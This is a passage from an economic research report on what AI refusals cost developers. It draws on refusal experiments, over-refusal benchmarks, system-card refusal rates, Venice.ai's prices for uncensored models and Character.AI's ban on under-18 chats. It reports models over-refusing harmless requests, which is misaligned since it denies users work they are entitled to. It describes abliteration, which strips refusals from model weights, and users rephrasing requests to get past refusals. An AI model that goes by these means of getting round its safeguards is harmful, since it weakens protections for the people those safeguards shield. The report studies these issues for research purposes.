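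GPT-4o had written five replies to every question: a full answer, a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that suggested a safer related topic, and what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance. Partial compliance gave general information without usable details and did not mention that anything was left out. Participants rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below come from adding the published effects to the score for a full answer.

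| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 |

A bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points. Adding an explanation removed about a fifth of that loss, and so did offering an alternative. Partial compliance removed about three fifths. If votes on Chatbot Arena changed in the same proportion, partial compliance would have cut the one-point loss from ethical refusals to about 0.4 points.

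Pasch's vote data show the same pattern. Responses that attempted the task but included an ethical disclaimer had a penalty of 7.3 points, about a fifth of the penalty for refusing. Among ethical refusals, longer ones did better, and those that referred to the content of the prompt did slightly better.

Zheng and colleagues' own figures don't support their further conclusion that people with malicious purposes resent refusals more than people with innocent ones. The regression behind the claim includes a variable for whether the chatbot reacted appropriately, meaning that it refused people with malicious purposes and helped those with innocent ones. The person's purpose and the chatbot's reply completely determine that variable, so the regression can't separate its effect from theirs, and the individual coefficients mean very little. When the coefficients are added together, which avoids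 this problem, a bare refusal lowers satisfaction by about 3.9 points for people with an innocent purpose and 3.0 for people with a malicious one. This fits Pasch's finding that voters punish refusals of unflagged prompts more than refusals of flagged ones.

Partial compliance may work less well outside an experiment. Participants rated each reply immediately, were only playing a role, and did not need the missing details. A user who acts on a deliberately vague answer may find out later that the answer omitted information. The silent downgrade in Claude Fable 5 drew objections partly because it was hidden, and partial compliance hides the safeguard similarly. Explaining a refusal recovers less satisfaction but avoids this risk.

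The way developers train models may also discourage partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues found that the nine models they tested used it less than other kinds of refusal. The six reward models they tested, which score replies during training, often ranked it last. One possible reason is that partial compliance gives a vague answer, which a program comparing replies on quality will score lower.

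### How often models refuse now

Pasch's figure of 2.66 percent describes old models, so the calculation needs a newer one. One source is over-refusal benchmarks, which measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. XSTest, the first, has 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench covered 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

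Because the prompts are chosen to be confusing, these scores don't directly measure how often models refuse everyday requests. A model that refuses 20 percent of a benchmark's prompts might refuse one ordinary request in a thousand. The benchmarks are more useful for comparing models.

An unrelated test, also called RefusalBench, compared how often models refused requests in 2025. For the *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply was a refusal. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including suicide and human trafficking, where refusing raises the score.

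Hermes 4's developers built a test from categories of requests that their competitors' models refuse, with higher scores meaning fewer refusals. Hermes 4, an open-weight model they describe as neutrally aligned, scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering. Grok 4 from xAI scored 51.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.2, Claude Sonnet 4 17.0 and GPT-5 11.3. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored lowest, at 4.8. Because of how the developers chose the categories, the test probably exaggerates the gap a typical customer would notice, but someone with requests of this kind had a strong reason to prefer some products to others. Many of the refusals were intended, so a low score isn't necessarily a sign of over-refusal.

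Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026 on research questions about designing proteins. They wrote three versions of each question: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a risky microbe, and one about a protein from a toxin or an especially dangerous microbe. On identical prompts, the models' refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent.

A high refusal rate didn't mean good protection. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh in overall refusals, but it was best at distinguishing the most dangerous category from the harmless one, refusing the former 79 percentage points more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than earlier versions. It refused more prompts overall, but no more of the most dangerous ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 hardly refused anything, including 15 additional prompts that openly asked for harmful results.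 A biologist annoyed by Opus 4.7 could therefore switch to a better-calibrated model or to one with almost no safeguards, and a count of lost customers wouldn't distinguish the two.

Outside such specialised fields, refusals of harmless requests have become rare. Developers report refusal rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* quotes rates from Anthropic's tests of harmless requests on sensitive topics: 0.13 percent for Opus 4.1, 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23 percent for Opus 4.5. *Section 8*, part of an online digest of a later card, lists 0.71 percent for Opus 4.6, 0.41 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 percent for Mythos Preview. The tests changed between cards, so differences between the rates may not mean much, but all of them are below 1 percent.

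Anthropic describes Opus 5's rate of refusing harmless requests as among the lowest of any recent model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while handling harmful ones more safely. Progress is less even in cybersecurity, where Anthropic found in coding tests that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

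Standard tests of harmless requests may also be easy for current models. Anthropic has added a separate, experimental set of harder requests. OpenAI builds its tests around conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates don't represent those in average traffic.

These numbers don't include the effect of filters. OpenAI, for example, tests its models without the filters used in the finished product. Filters made a large difference for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal by the model itself, but its filters intercepted many requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8 percent of the tasks, mostly science questions, in an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of its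 biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, puts the rate at around 5 percent of a user's ordinary queries and adds that the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

Anthropic later made the filters in Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless uses, but they were still more likely to trigger than the filters on Opus 5. The company deliberately accepted some of this extra blocking to leave a wider safety margin, because the model had become better at cyberattacks.

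The frequency-times-severity calculation can now use newer rates, on the assumption that voters still dislike refusals as much as Pasch found.

| Case | Frequency | Estimated loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average model in Pasch's data | 2.66% | 1.0 point |
| Opus 4.6, harmless requests on sensitive topics | 0.71% | 0.3 points |
| Mythos Preview, harmless requests on sensitive topics | 0.06% | 0.02 points |
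| Fable 5's filters, ordinary queries | about 5% | at most 1.9 points |

The rates for Anthropic's models cover only sensitive topics, so the loss across all requests should be smaller still. The figure for Fable 5 is an upper bound because users got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal, and a slightly worse answer is presumably much less annoying than none. The average is irrelevant for a biologist or security tester whose questions almost all trigger the filters, because they pay for Fable 5 and mostly get Opus 4.8.

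Refusal rates can also change without notice. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. The models refused between 1.2 and 3.9 percent of the time. Rates like these overstate ethical refusals because they count refusals for any reason. In GPT-4.1's first round, 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the text. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel, and the next month GPT-5 began refusing some about abortion pills. OpenAI had announced neither change. An estimate that multiplies a penalty by a refusal rate therefore depends on when the rate was measured.

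Some evidence suggests that refusals can be better calibrated without weakening protection. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that open-weight models often decide whether to refuse first, then use their reasoning to justify the decision. They trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to consider the harmful reading of a prompt in its private reasoning, and rewarded it separately for a safe final answer. It balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size. This result is far from proof for the largest models, but the system cards for Astra and Opus 5 also suggest that this balance can be improved.

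### How far to trust the votes

Chatbot Arena's voters chose to visit a chatbot comparison site, so they are probably more interested in AI than most customers. Some visit to find out what the models will refuse. Someone who asks for a racist joke just to see what happens adds to the count of refusals without wanting the joke. Such tests inflate the frequency of refusals in Pasch's data, and they may also inflate the measured dislike of refusals, since a refusal is a dull result for the person testing.

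Voters also pay nothing and bear no consequences. If a model explains how to forge a prescription, the voter can reward it for being helpful. A pharmacy with the same model on its website would judge that answer very differently. The penalty therefore reflects the preferences of people choosing for themselves and can't be applied to businesses that are responsible for what a model tells their customers.

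The side-by-side format probably exaggerates the penalty as well. A voter sees the refusal next to another model's answer, whereas someone using a single chatbot sees only the refusal. Pasch also left out longer conversations, so the results don't cover users who rephrased their request or explained themselves after a refusal. A nurse who is refused an answer about lethal doses may well get one after mentioning that they work in a hospital.

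But votes on single replies may understate the harm refusals do when models work as agents, a growing use of AI in which they carry out many steps in a row. Weidener and colleagues point out that in automated research, a refusal at any step ends the whole job. A model that refuses 1 percent of steps at random would finish only about 60 percent of 50-step jobs, unless the software retries or hands the step to another model. A customer running such jobs would find that refusal rate intolerable, though someone chatting with the same model might not notice it.

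The largest gap is between disliking a reply and leaving a service. Kireyev and Vitorino have built a market model on the same kind of votes, but voting is free and doesn't commit anyone to anything. Zheng and colleagues came a little closer to measuring whether people would leave by asking how likely they were to keep using the chatbot. A bare refusal lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.5 out of 7, but the chatbot was new to the participants and they had no subscription to cancel. A subscriber who gets dozens of good answers for every refusal has far more reason to stay.

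## Estimating what users would pay: market prices and choice experiments

Market prices and choice experiments can help show whether anyone would pay to avoid a refusal, which votes on Chatbot Arena can't. Prices are useful if the same company sells a model both with and without its safeguards. Buyers spend real money, but they are paying for many things besides the missing safeguards. Choice experiments can isolate the safeguards, though participants usually pay nothing.

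### Comparing like with like

The most useful prices come from Venice.ai, which sells access to other developers' models. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reports that the company, founded in 2024, pitches itself as a private and unrestricted alternative to chatbots such as ChatGPT. In early December 2026 it offered about 140 text models, including the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Eleven of them had names indicating that someone had modified them not to refuse requests.

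Hosts charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text a user sends. To isolate any premium for fewer safeguards, a researcher needs to compare the prices of an altered model and its unaltered base from the same host on the same date, with the same speed and privacy terms.

Whether Venice's first uncensored model sold at a premium depends on which model it is compared with. According to 10a Labs, the creator of the Dolphin models built it from Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. It reportedly refused 2.2 percent of the time, and it cost $0.20 per million input tokens. That is four times the $0.05 that OpenRouter's *Mistral* lists for the unmodified base. But it is 60 percent less than the $0.50 that Venice charged in March 2026 for its own ordinary Mistral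 model, a slightly newer release, according to TypingMind's *Venice Medium*. In April, a model directory's page, *Venice*, listed the uncensored model as free.

Price differences between hosts can be larger than any premium for fewer safeguards. Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* lists the ordinary DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at half Venice's price. The date also matters because prices change quickly. Venice's *Models* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2.50 per million input tokens on November 22, 2026, and the price had doubled by early December. Speed can affect the price even more, since Venice charges five times the normal rate for an "ultrafast" version of one DeepSeek model.

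Venice's December price list contains four pairs of models that match on base model, host, date and privacy terms. It doesn't give their speeds, which may differ slightly within each pair.

| Model | Ordinary version, input / output | Version without refusals, input / output | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.33 / $1.32 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.33 / $1.32 | 10% |
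| GLM 5.3 Flash | $0.15 / $0.50 | $0.165 / $0.55 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, encrypted | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.375 / $1.50 | 25% |

These premiums are small in dollar terms. Someone who sends 5 million tokens a month and receives 1 million would pay $2.70 for the ordinary DeepSeek model and $2.97 for the uncensored one, a difference of 27 cents. With encryption, the difference is 68 cents.

### What a 10 percent premium means

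The premium is exactly 10 percent for models from two different developers, which looks more like a standard markup than a price based on what each model's buyers would pay. Some of the premium may cover higher costs per user, because an altered model probably has fewer users to split the cost of the machines that run it.

Competition would keep the premium small even if some buyers would pay much more. Anyone can download an abliterated model for free and rent a computer to run it, so a host that charged triple would soon lose its customers to a cheaper one. People who bought the abliterated version could have picked the ordinary one from the same list, so they were willing to pay at least 10 percent more, and perhaps far more. People who chose the ordinary version either wouldn't pay the extra 10 percent or didn't want the abliterated one at any price.

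Some sellers charge much more. Abliteration AI offers its own altered version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through Venice at $1.25 for input and $2.50 for output, about four times the ordinary input rate and twice the ordinary output rate. Venice Uncensored 1.2, the successor to the model that Venice commissioned, costs $0.20 and $0.90. An ordinary Mistral Small on the same list costs $0.075 and $0.20, but Venice doesn't state which base the newer uncensored model uses, so the two may not share one. Listed prices also don't establish that anyone pays them. Venice's uncensored DeepSeek costs about a quarter as much for input as Abliteration AI's, and quite possibly hardly anyone buys the more expensive one.

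### How much Venice earns

Venice's total revenue gives a rough idea of the size of this market. CFi.CN's *隐私AI平台Venice融资6500万 估值10亿成独角兽* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts it at more than $70 million a year as of July 2026, with 3 million active users, and says the company is profitable. That is about $2 per active user per month. Any per-user figure is approximate, because the report also gives 850,000 unique visitors, which can't cover the same period as the 3 million active users.

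A copy of Venice's plan page, wombatech.pages.dev's *Pricing*, lists paid plans at $18 and $68 a month. If all the revenue came from the $18 plan, Venice would have about 324,000 subscribers, or 11 percent of its active users. The true number is probably lower, since some customers choose the $68 plan and others pay by the token.

Those subscriptions are weak evidence of willingness to pay for fewer safeguards. The free plan is already described as "private & uncensored", with a limit of 10 text prompts a day. People who upgrade get unlimited text prompts, more models and more images. Some may mostly use Claude or GPT through Venice, with those models' usual safeguards.

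Even if all of Venice's revenue came from users paying to avoid refusals, the total would be small. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft together earned $14.2 billion from consumer generative AI worldwide in 2025. Venice's revenue is about 0.5 percent of that, and would be a smaller share of 2026 revenue. Judging by Ollama's download counts, uncensored versions of recent models have a similar share, around 1 percent. The two figures are close partly by luck, because Venice is only one of many sellers and its revenue also includes payments for privacy and ordinary models.

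*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found an advertisement for an uncensored service at $35 to $75 a month.

### The price paid in quality

Removing refusals can make a model worse, and that loss is part of what users give up for fewer refusals. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scores 84.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to medicine. An abliterated version with about 216,000 downloads scores 83.8 percent, a drop small enough to be noise.

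The same version does clearly worse on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. In the format with only one correct option, its score falls from 40.3 to 34.5 percent. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* led to abliteration, also saw an unusually large drop on this test. Perhaps the edit makes a model more agreeable in general, and so more likely to accept popular mistakes as well as dangerous requests. The publisher of the altered Qwen model calls its own method crude, and a more careful edit might do less damage.

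A buyer who knows about this loss and still pays 10 percent extra must value the lack of refusals at more than 10 percent. But many buyers probably don't know about it. A model that refuses nothing can seem more capable than the original to someone who never checks its facts.

An uncensored model can trail the best closed models by much more than it loses from the edit. The base of Venice's first uncensored model scored 12.7 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to another directory page, *Mistral*. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November 2026. The index may have changed between the two scores, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. Uncensored versions of newer models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash should be much closer to the frontier.

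This gap makes it misleading to compare an uncensored model with a leading closed one. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 for input and $40 for output on Venice, at least 24 times as much as the uncensored DeepSeek. Customers pay more for a better model rather than for its safeguards, which they accept. This suggests that for much serious work, ability matters far more than occasional refusals.

### How a choice experiment finds a price

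In a choice experiment, researchers set the features and prices themselves, so they can vary the safeguards and keep everything else the same. They usually analyse the answers with a conditional logit, a statistical model of how an option's features affect its chance of being chosen.

The model gives each plan a score. With one feature, a content restriction, the score is

V = b_restriction × restriction + b_price × price

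Here "restriction" is 1 if the plan has the restriction and 0 if it doesn't. Real choices also depend on moods, habits and tastes that the researcher can't see. The conditional logit treats these as random, with a particular bell-like distribution, which leads to a simple formula for the chance that someone picks plan A over plan B:

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

A computer finds the coefficients that best fit the choices people made. Willingness to pay for a feature is then

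−(feature coefficient) / (price coefficient)

As an invented example, suppose the coefficients are −0.24 for the restriction and −0.08 for each dollar of monthly price. Then willingness to pay for the restriction is −(−0.24) / (−0.08) = −$3 a month. The minus sign means that people dislike the restriction, and the developer would have to cut the monthly price by $3 to make up for it.

The probability formula gives the same answer. If two plans cost the same and only one has the restriction, the chance that a user chooses the restricted plan is exp(−0.24) / (exp(−0.24) + 1), or 44 percent. A $3 discount on that plan adds 0.24 to its score, which makes the two scores equal and raises the chance to 50 percent. Without the discount, the restriction changes the choice of only 6 people in 100, because most choose for other reasons.

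Dividing by the price coefficient makes the result sensitive to how seriously participants take the price. If they gave prices only half the weight they would when spending their own money, the price coefficient would be −0.04, and the same dislike of the restriction would appear to be worth $6.

The basic model, the conditional logit, also predicts switching badly when some options are close substitutes. Suppose 80 percent of people choose a mainstream chatbot and 20 percent choose an uncensored one, and then a second, almost identical uncensored chatbot appears. Most of its users should come from the first uncensored one, leaving the mainstream chatbot near 80 percent. A conditional logit would take customers from both in proportion to their shares, putting the mainstream chatbot at 67 percent. The model could therefore greatly overestimate how many customers a mainstream chatbot would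 lose.

### What users say they would pay

The closest published experiment with prices, Zou's (2026) *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, is about privacy rather than refusals. It surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each person made six choices between two imaginary plans and could take neither. The plans varied in monthly price and in whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them and whether answers contained sponsored content.

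| Feature | Value per month | Effect on the chance of choosing a plan |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | +11.6 points |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points |

People valued keeping human reviewers out at $9.45 for non-sensitive tasks and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, but the value they put on avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed. They seem to have considered each feature separately instead of putting a higher value on everything that sounded good, which makes the results more credible.

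The dollar amounts are harder to believe, and Zou describes them as relative valuations, not market prices. Zou found that more than 80 percent of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Some may not have known that such plans exist, since about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote.

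An estimate of what chatbots are worth altogether gives another reason for doubt. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a single, randomly assigned amount from $1 to $500. They fitted a curve to the share who said yes at each amount and estimated that half would accept about $11.40. This median was up from about $3 in July 2025.

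The mean was much higher, at $124.50, because some people value chatbots highly. Twelve percent turned down even $500. The calculation stops at $500, so the true mean could be higher.

The typical user would therefore give up every chatbot for about the same amount that Zou's participants would supposedly pay to keep human reviewers out of one. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which makes the two results even harder to reconcile. Zou's figure is closer to an average than a median, so people with strong feelings may have pulled it up. Zou also left out the choices in which people took neither plan, so anyone who would rather quit than pay didn't lower the estimate. I think the ranking of the three features is probably right and the dollar values are probably too high.

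The median also limits how much refusals can matter to most people. Someone who would give up all chatbots for $11.40 a month can't lose more than that when one chatbot adds a filter. They would usually lose much less, because they could take the blocked request elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggest that the average user may find it easy to switch between such tools. The limit doesn't apply to heavy users. The median valuation was about $37 a month higher among regular AI users than among infrequent users, and some regular users could lose a lot from a refusal.

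### Embarrassment

Estimates tend to be higher when the money is imaginary, but embarrassment can lower them. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, ran an experiment with 1,989 Americans on five uses of a chatbot: administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least. Making the product free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance, as though something other than price was putting people off.

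Ash and colleagues also asked participants how interested other people would be. Participants rated others' interest higher than their own, and the gap was larger for the less popular uses. They conclude that stigma leads people to understate what they want. After correcting for this, they estimate that a free romantic companion makes users better off on balance, rather than worse off.

That correction depends on people accurately judging what others want. Someone with no interest in an AI girlfriend might believe, after reading enough news stories, that everybody else wants one. The gap between beliefs about others and stated interest would then come from a mistake, and correcting for it would overstate demand.

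Market evidence suggests that at least some of the hidden demand is real. Lin and colleagues found websites running on uncensored models, and most of them offered sexual role-play, the use closest to the one that came last in the survey. Venice charges more than twice as much for its uncensored role-play model ($0.50 for input and $2.00 for output) as for its general one. The role-play model may be bigger and cost more to run, but Venice presumably wouldn't keep offering it if nobody bought it.

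An anonymous online survey should reduce embarrassment, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue about theirs. Some embarrassment will remain, because some people don't like to admit such wishes even to themselves.

### Why privacy confuses both methods

As with downloads, a person who runs an uncensored model on a laptop may mainly want privacy, or to avoid advertisements and fees.

Zou's estimates show how large this problem could be. The three features in that experiment have a combined estimated value of $20.63 a month, and a model on one's own computer has all of them. By that measure, someone who doesn't care about refusals might pay about $20 a month to switch from a chatbot that lacks those features. Even a quarter of that would exceed the $3 in the invented example, and a researcher who attributed the whole switch to refusals would badly overestimate the demand for fewer safeguards.

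Free copies can also make Venice's revenue understate demand. The people who care most about avoiding refusals may be the most willing to learn how to run a model at home. Anyone who does this pays nothing and doesn't appear in Venice's revenue. A market estimate can therefore include people who only want privacy and miss people who strongly want uncensored models.

Comparing versions of a model that differ in only one feature avoids some of this confusion. Venice charges the same for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 with or without encryption, but 25 percent more for an encrypted version with refusals removed than for the ordinary encrypted one. Privacy can't explain that premium, because both versions are encrypted. For other models, such as Google's Gemma 4 26B, the versions differ in both features. Venice sells the uncensored version only with encryption, at $0.19 for input, and the ordinary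 version only without it, at $0.13. Encryption adds nothing to the price of some models and 25 percent to Kimi K3.1 Pro, so there is no reliable way to divide Gemma's 46 percent premium between encryption and the removal of refusals.

Survey participants can also confuse fewer refusals with more privacy. If a question offers an "uncensored" plan and doesn't mention privacy, some people will assume the plan comes from a small company that doesn't keep records. Others may assume it is less capable or not quite legal. Their answers would then reflect those guesses as well as their views on refusals.

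### An experiment that would price refusals

We found no experiment that directly puts a price on refusals or content rules. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems with different ethical features. Avoiding harm had a coefficient of 0.144, compared with 0.049 for freedom and autonomy, on a scale where solidarity, the least popular of the 11 principles, was set to zero and privacy, the most popular, had 0.226.

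The participants were imagining a medical diagnosis, a loan application or a course of study, so the harm they wanted to avoid was to themselves. Their choices don't show that people also prefer safeguards to freedom when the safeguards mostly protect others, as a refusal to write malware does. The experiment also had no prices, so the coefficients don't convert into dollars.

Carroll and colleagues found large differences between people. About 47 percent were almost indifferent to every principle except responsibility, while 8 percent cared intensely about avoiding harm. An experiment on refusals would probably find a similar split, with most people indifferent and a few who care a lot.

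That split affects how much a safeguard costs the developer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 customers on a $20 monthly plan would need an average discount of $3 a month to accept a restriction. If every customer needed $3, compensating them all would cost $300 a month. But the average would also be $3 if five customers needed $60 each and the other 95 didn't care. The developer could then let the five leave and lose only $100 a month. In that case, a developer who knew only the average would overestimate the cost threefold.

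A suitable experiment could build on Zou's, with features like these:

| Feature | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Monthly price | $0, $10, $20 or $40 |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 20 |
| Sexual fiction for adults | Allowed, allowed after an age check, or refused |
| Code for testing computer security | Allowed, allowed for verified professionals, or refused |
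| Human review of conversations | Never or sometimes |
| Where the model runs | The company's servers or the user's computer |
| Quality of answers | Same as the user's current chatbot or noticeably worse |

Mistaken refusals and content rules need separate rows because a developer can reduce mistaken refusals without giving up any protection. Privacy and quality also need their own rows, varied independently, so that participants don't have to guess them. Participants should see examples of refused requests from the kinds of work they do, as well as the rate "1 in 100", because few people know how annoying a 1 percent refusal rate would be.

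Participants' answers would be more reliable if they were spending real money. The researchers could give each participant $40, pick one of their choices at random, provide that plan for a month and let them keep the rest of the money. Someone who said they would pay $20 to avoid refusals might then have to pay it. The researchers could also count how often people used the features they had paid for, as long as they recorded only totals and told participants so in advance. Reading the conversations would bring back the embarrassment and the privacy problem.

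The sample would need extra crime writers, nurses, security testers and users of companion chatbots. If 5 percent of users care strongly about safeguards, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 100 of them, too few to compare their reasons. Researchers would then weight the answers to match the whole population and fit a model that allows for several groups with different preferences, as Carroll and colleagues did.

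Even this experiment couldn't price every safeguard, because researchers can ethically deliver a plan that writes explicit fiction but not one that helps people make bombs. For the most dangerous requests, they would have to estimate willingness to pay from market evidence, and buyers in those markets have strong reasons to hide.

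## Attributing lost and gained users to a change in safeguards

Surveys and niche sellers reach only some of the people who might pay to avoid a safeguard. When a developer changes the rules of a popular chatbot, millions of ordinary users have to decide whether to stay, and the developer gains or loses customers. It can count the users who leave fairly easily, but estimating how many would have left anyway is much harder.

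### The before-and-after method

The first step is to date the change. This can be awkward, because a company may announce a limit, phase it in and fully enforce it only weeks later, and some users will leave at the announcement. The researcher then chooses an outcome, such as cancellations, active users, revenue or share of use, and a comparison service that kept its rules. The comparison gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the change:

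effect = % change at the service that changed its rules − % change at the comparison service

Suppose a chatbot with a million weekly users adds a filter and has 900,000 eight weeks later, a fall of 10 percent. Over the same weeks, a similar chatbot without the filter loses 4 percent of its users. The filter's estimated effect is the difference, a loss of 6 percent, or 60,000 of the 100,000 lost users.

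A close rival makes a poor comparison because unhappy users switch to it. If two services have 1,000 users each and 100 move from the first to the second, the first loses 10 percent of its users and the second grows by 10 percent. Subtracting the second change from the first then gives a loss of 20 percent, twice the true figure. A better comparison is a service with similar users that few would treat as a substitute, or a group of users at the same company whom the change didn't affect.

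The researcher also has to list what else changed, such as prices, rival models and lawsuits, and check whether the number of users later returned to its earlier trend. If a company drops a safeguard and its users come back, a rival's new model is less likely to be why they left.

The trend matters a great deal in this market because AI models lose market share quickly even when their safeguards don't change. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed every model version sold through the marketplace OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading version's share of revenue typically halved within 12 weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

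The decline also depends on the task. A leading version lost about 8 percent of its programming share each week but only 2.4 percent of its role-play share, which compounds over eight weeks to losses of 48 percent and 17 percent. A developer that added a filter and then lost half its programming share in two months would have lost almost as much without the filter.

These different rates suggest a useful test. A new filter on sexual content should affect a model's role play but hardly affect its programming. Suppose the model's share of role play fell by 40 percent in eight weeks instead of the expected 17, while its share of programming fell at the usual rate. Role play would then be about 27 percent below its trend, and a better rival model would be an unlikely reason, since it should have taken programmers too. (The trend for role play is itself uncertain, because people keep adopting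 a model for role play during most of its first year.)

Measured losses can differ greatly depending on the outcome chosen. Among leading versions still on sale a year later, the typical one had lost 91 percent of its share of tokens but only 8 percent of its revenue, because the market had grown about twelvefold. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 1 percent of the lost share, which is indistinguishable from zero, came from versions becoming less appealing in themselves, apart from competition. Filters that developers added after launch can therefore explain little of the loss, on average. The estimate does not cover safeguards that were there from the start, since those would have lowered a model's share before the measurement began.

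Individual users also come and go quickly. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed OpenRouter accounts up to April 2026 and found that the median account was active on three days. Of the accounts that tried a model from one of five big developers, 6 to 13 percent were still active in the twelfth week. Closed and open-weight models kept similar shares of their new users, 5.4 and 4.8 percent. If refusals were driving many people away from closed models, one might expect those models to keep a smaller share, although their higher quality could be hiding the effect.

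Some users who leave come back. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again two or three months after first use, apparently because people had tried other models and returned. Counting everyone absent for a month as lost will therefore overestimate how many users a change in safeguards drove away.

### Character.AI's limits on under-18s

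The clearest consumer case is Character.AI, a site where people chat with user-created characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on October 29, 2025, the company announced an end to open-ended chats for users under 18. According to the research company Sacra, it first limited these chats to two hours a day, then banned them from November 25 and introduced age checks using biometric scans or government ID. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News, 2026) reports that families had sued, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the site.

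Dataconomy (2025) reports that under-18 use had already declined noticeably before the ban, after earlier safeguards that included filtered characters, limits on romantic conversations and a tool for parents. Those safeguards may have caused the decline, but a comparison that starts in October 2025 would wrongly attribute all of it to the ban.

A year after the announcement, the public figures look like this:

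| Outcome | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | About 20 million | More than 20 million |
| Total revenue, yearly rate | $30 million in July 2025 | About $30 million |
| Advertising revenue per month | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Paying subscribers | No figure | About 139,000 |

The first two rows are weak evidence that the ban changed nothing. The earlier figures are Sacra's estimates, and the later ones come from a Chinese news report, *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), which may be repeating the old numbers. Advertising at $2.5 million a month would bring in $30 million a year before counting subscriptions, so the later revenue figure is probably out of date or incomplete.

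The advertising figures are firmer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that advertising revenue grew fivefold in 13 months. If that period ended shortly before the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it began before the ban. But a site can lose users and still earn more from advertising if it shows more advertisements to those who stay. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, describes a company that made its product worse and still used up its cash. A worse product is another reason for both adults and teenagers to leave.

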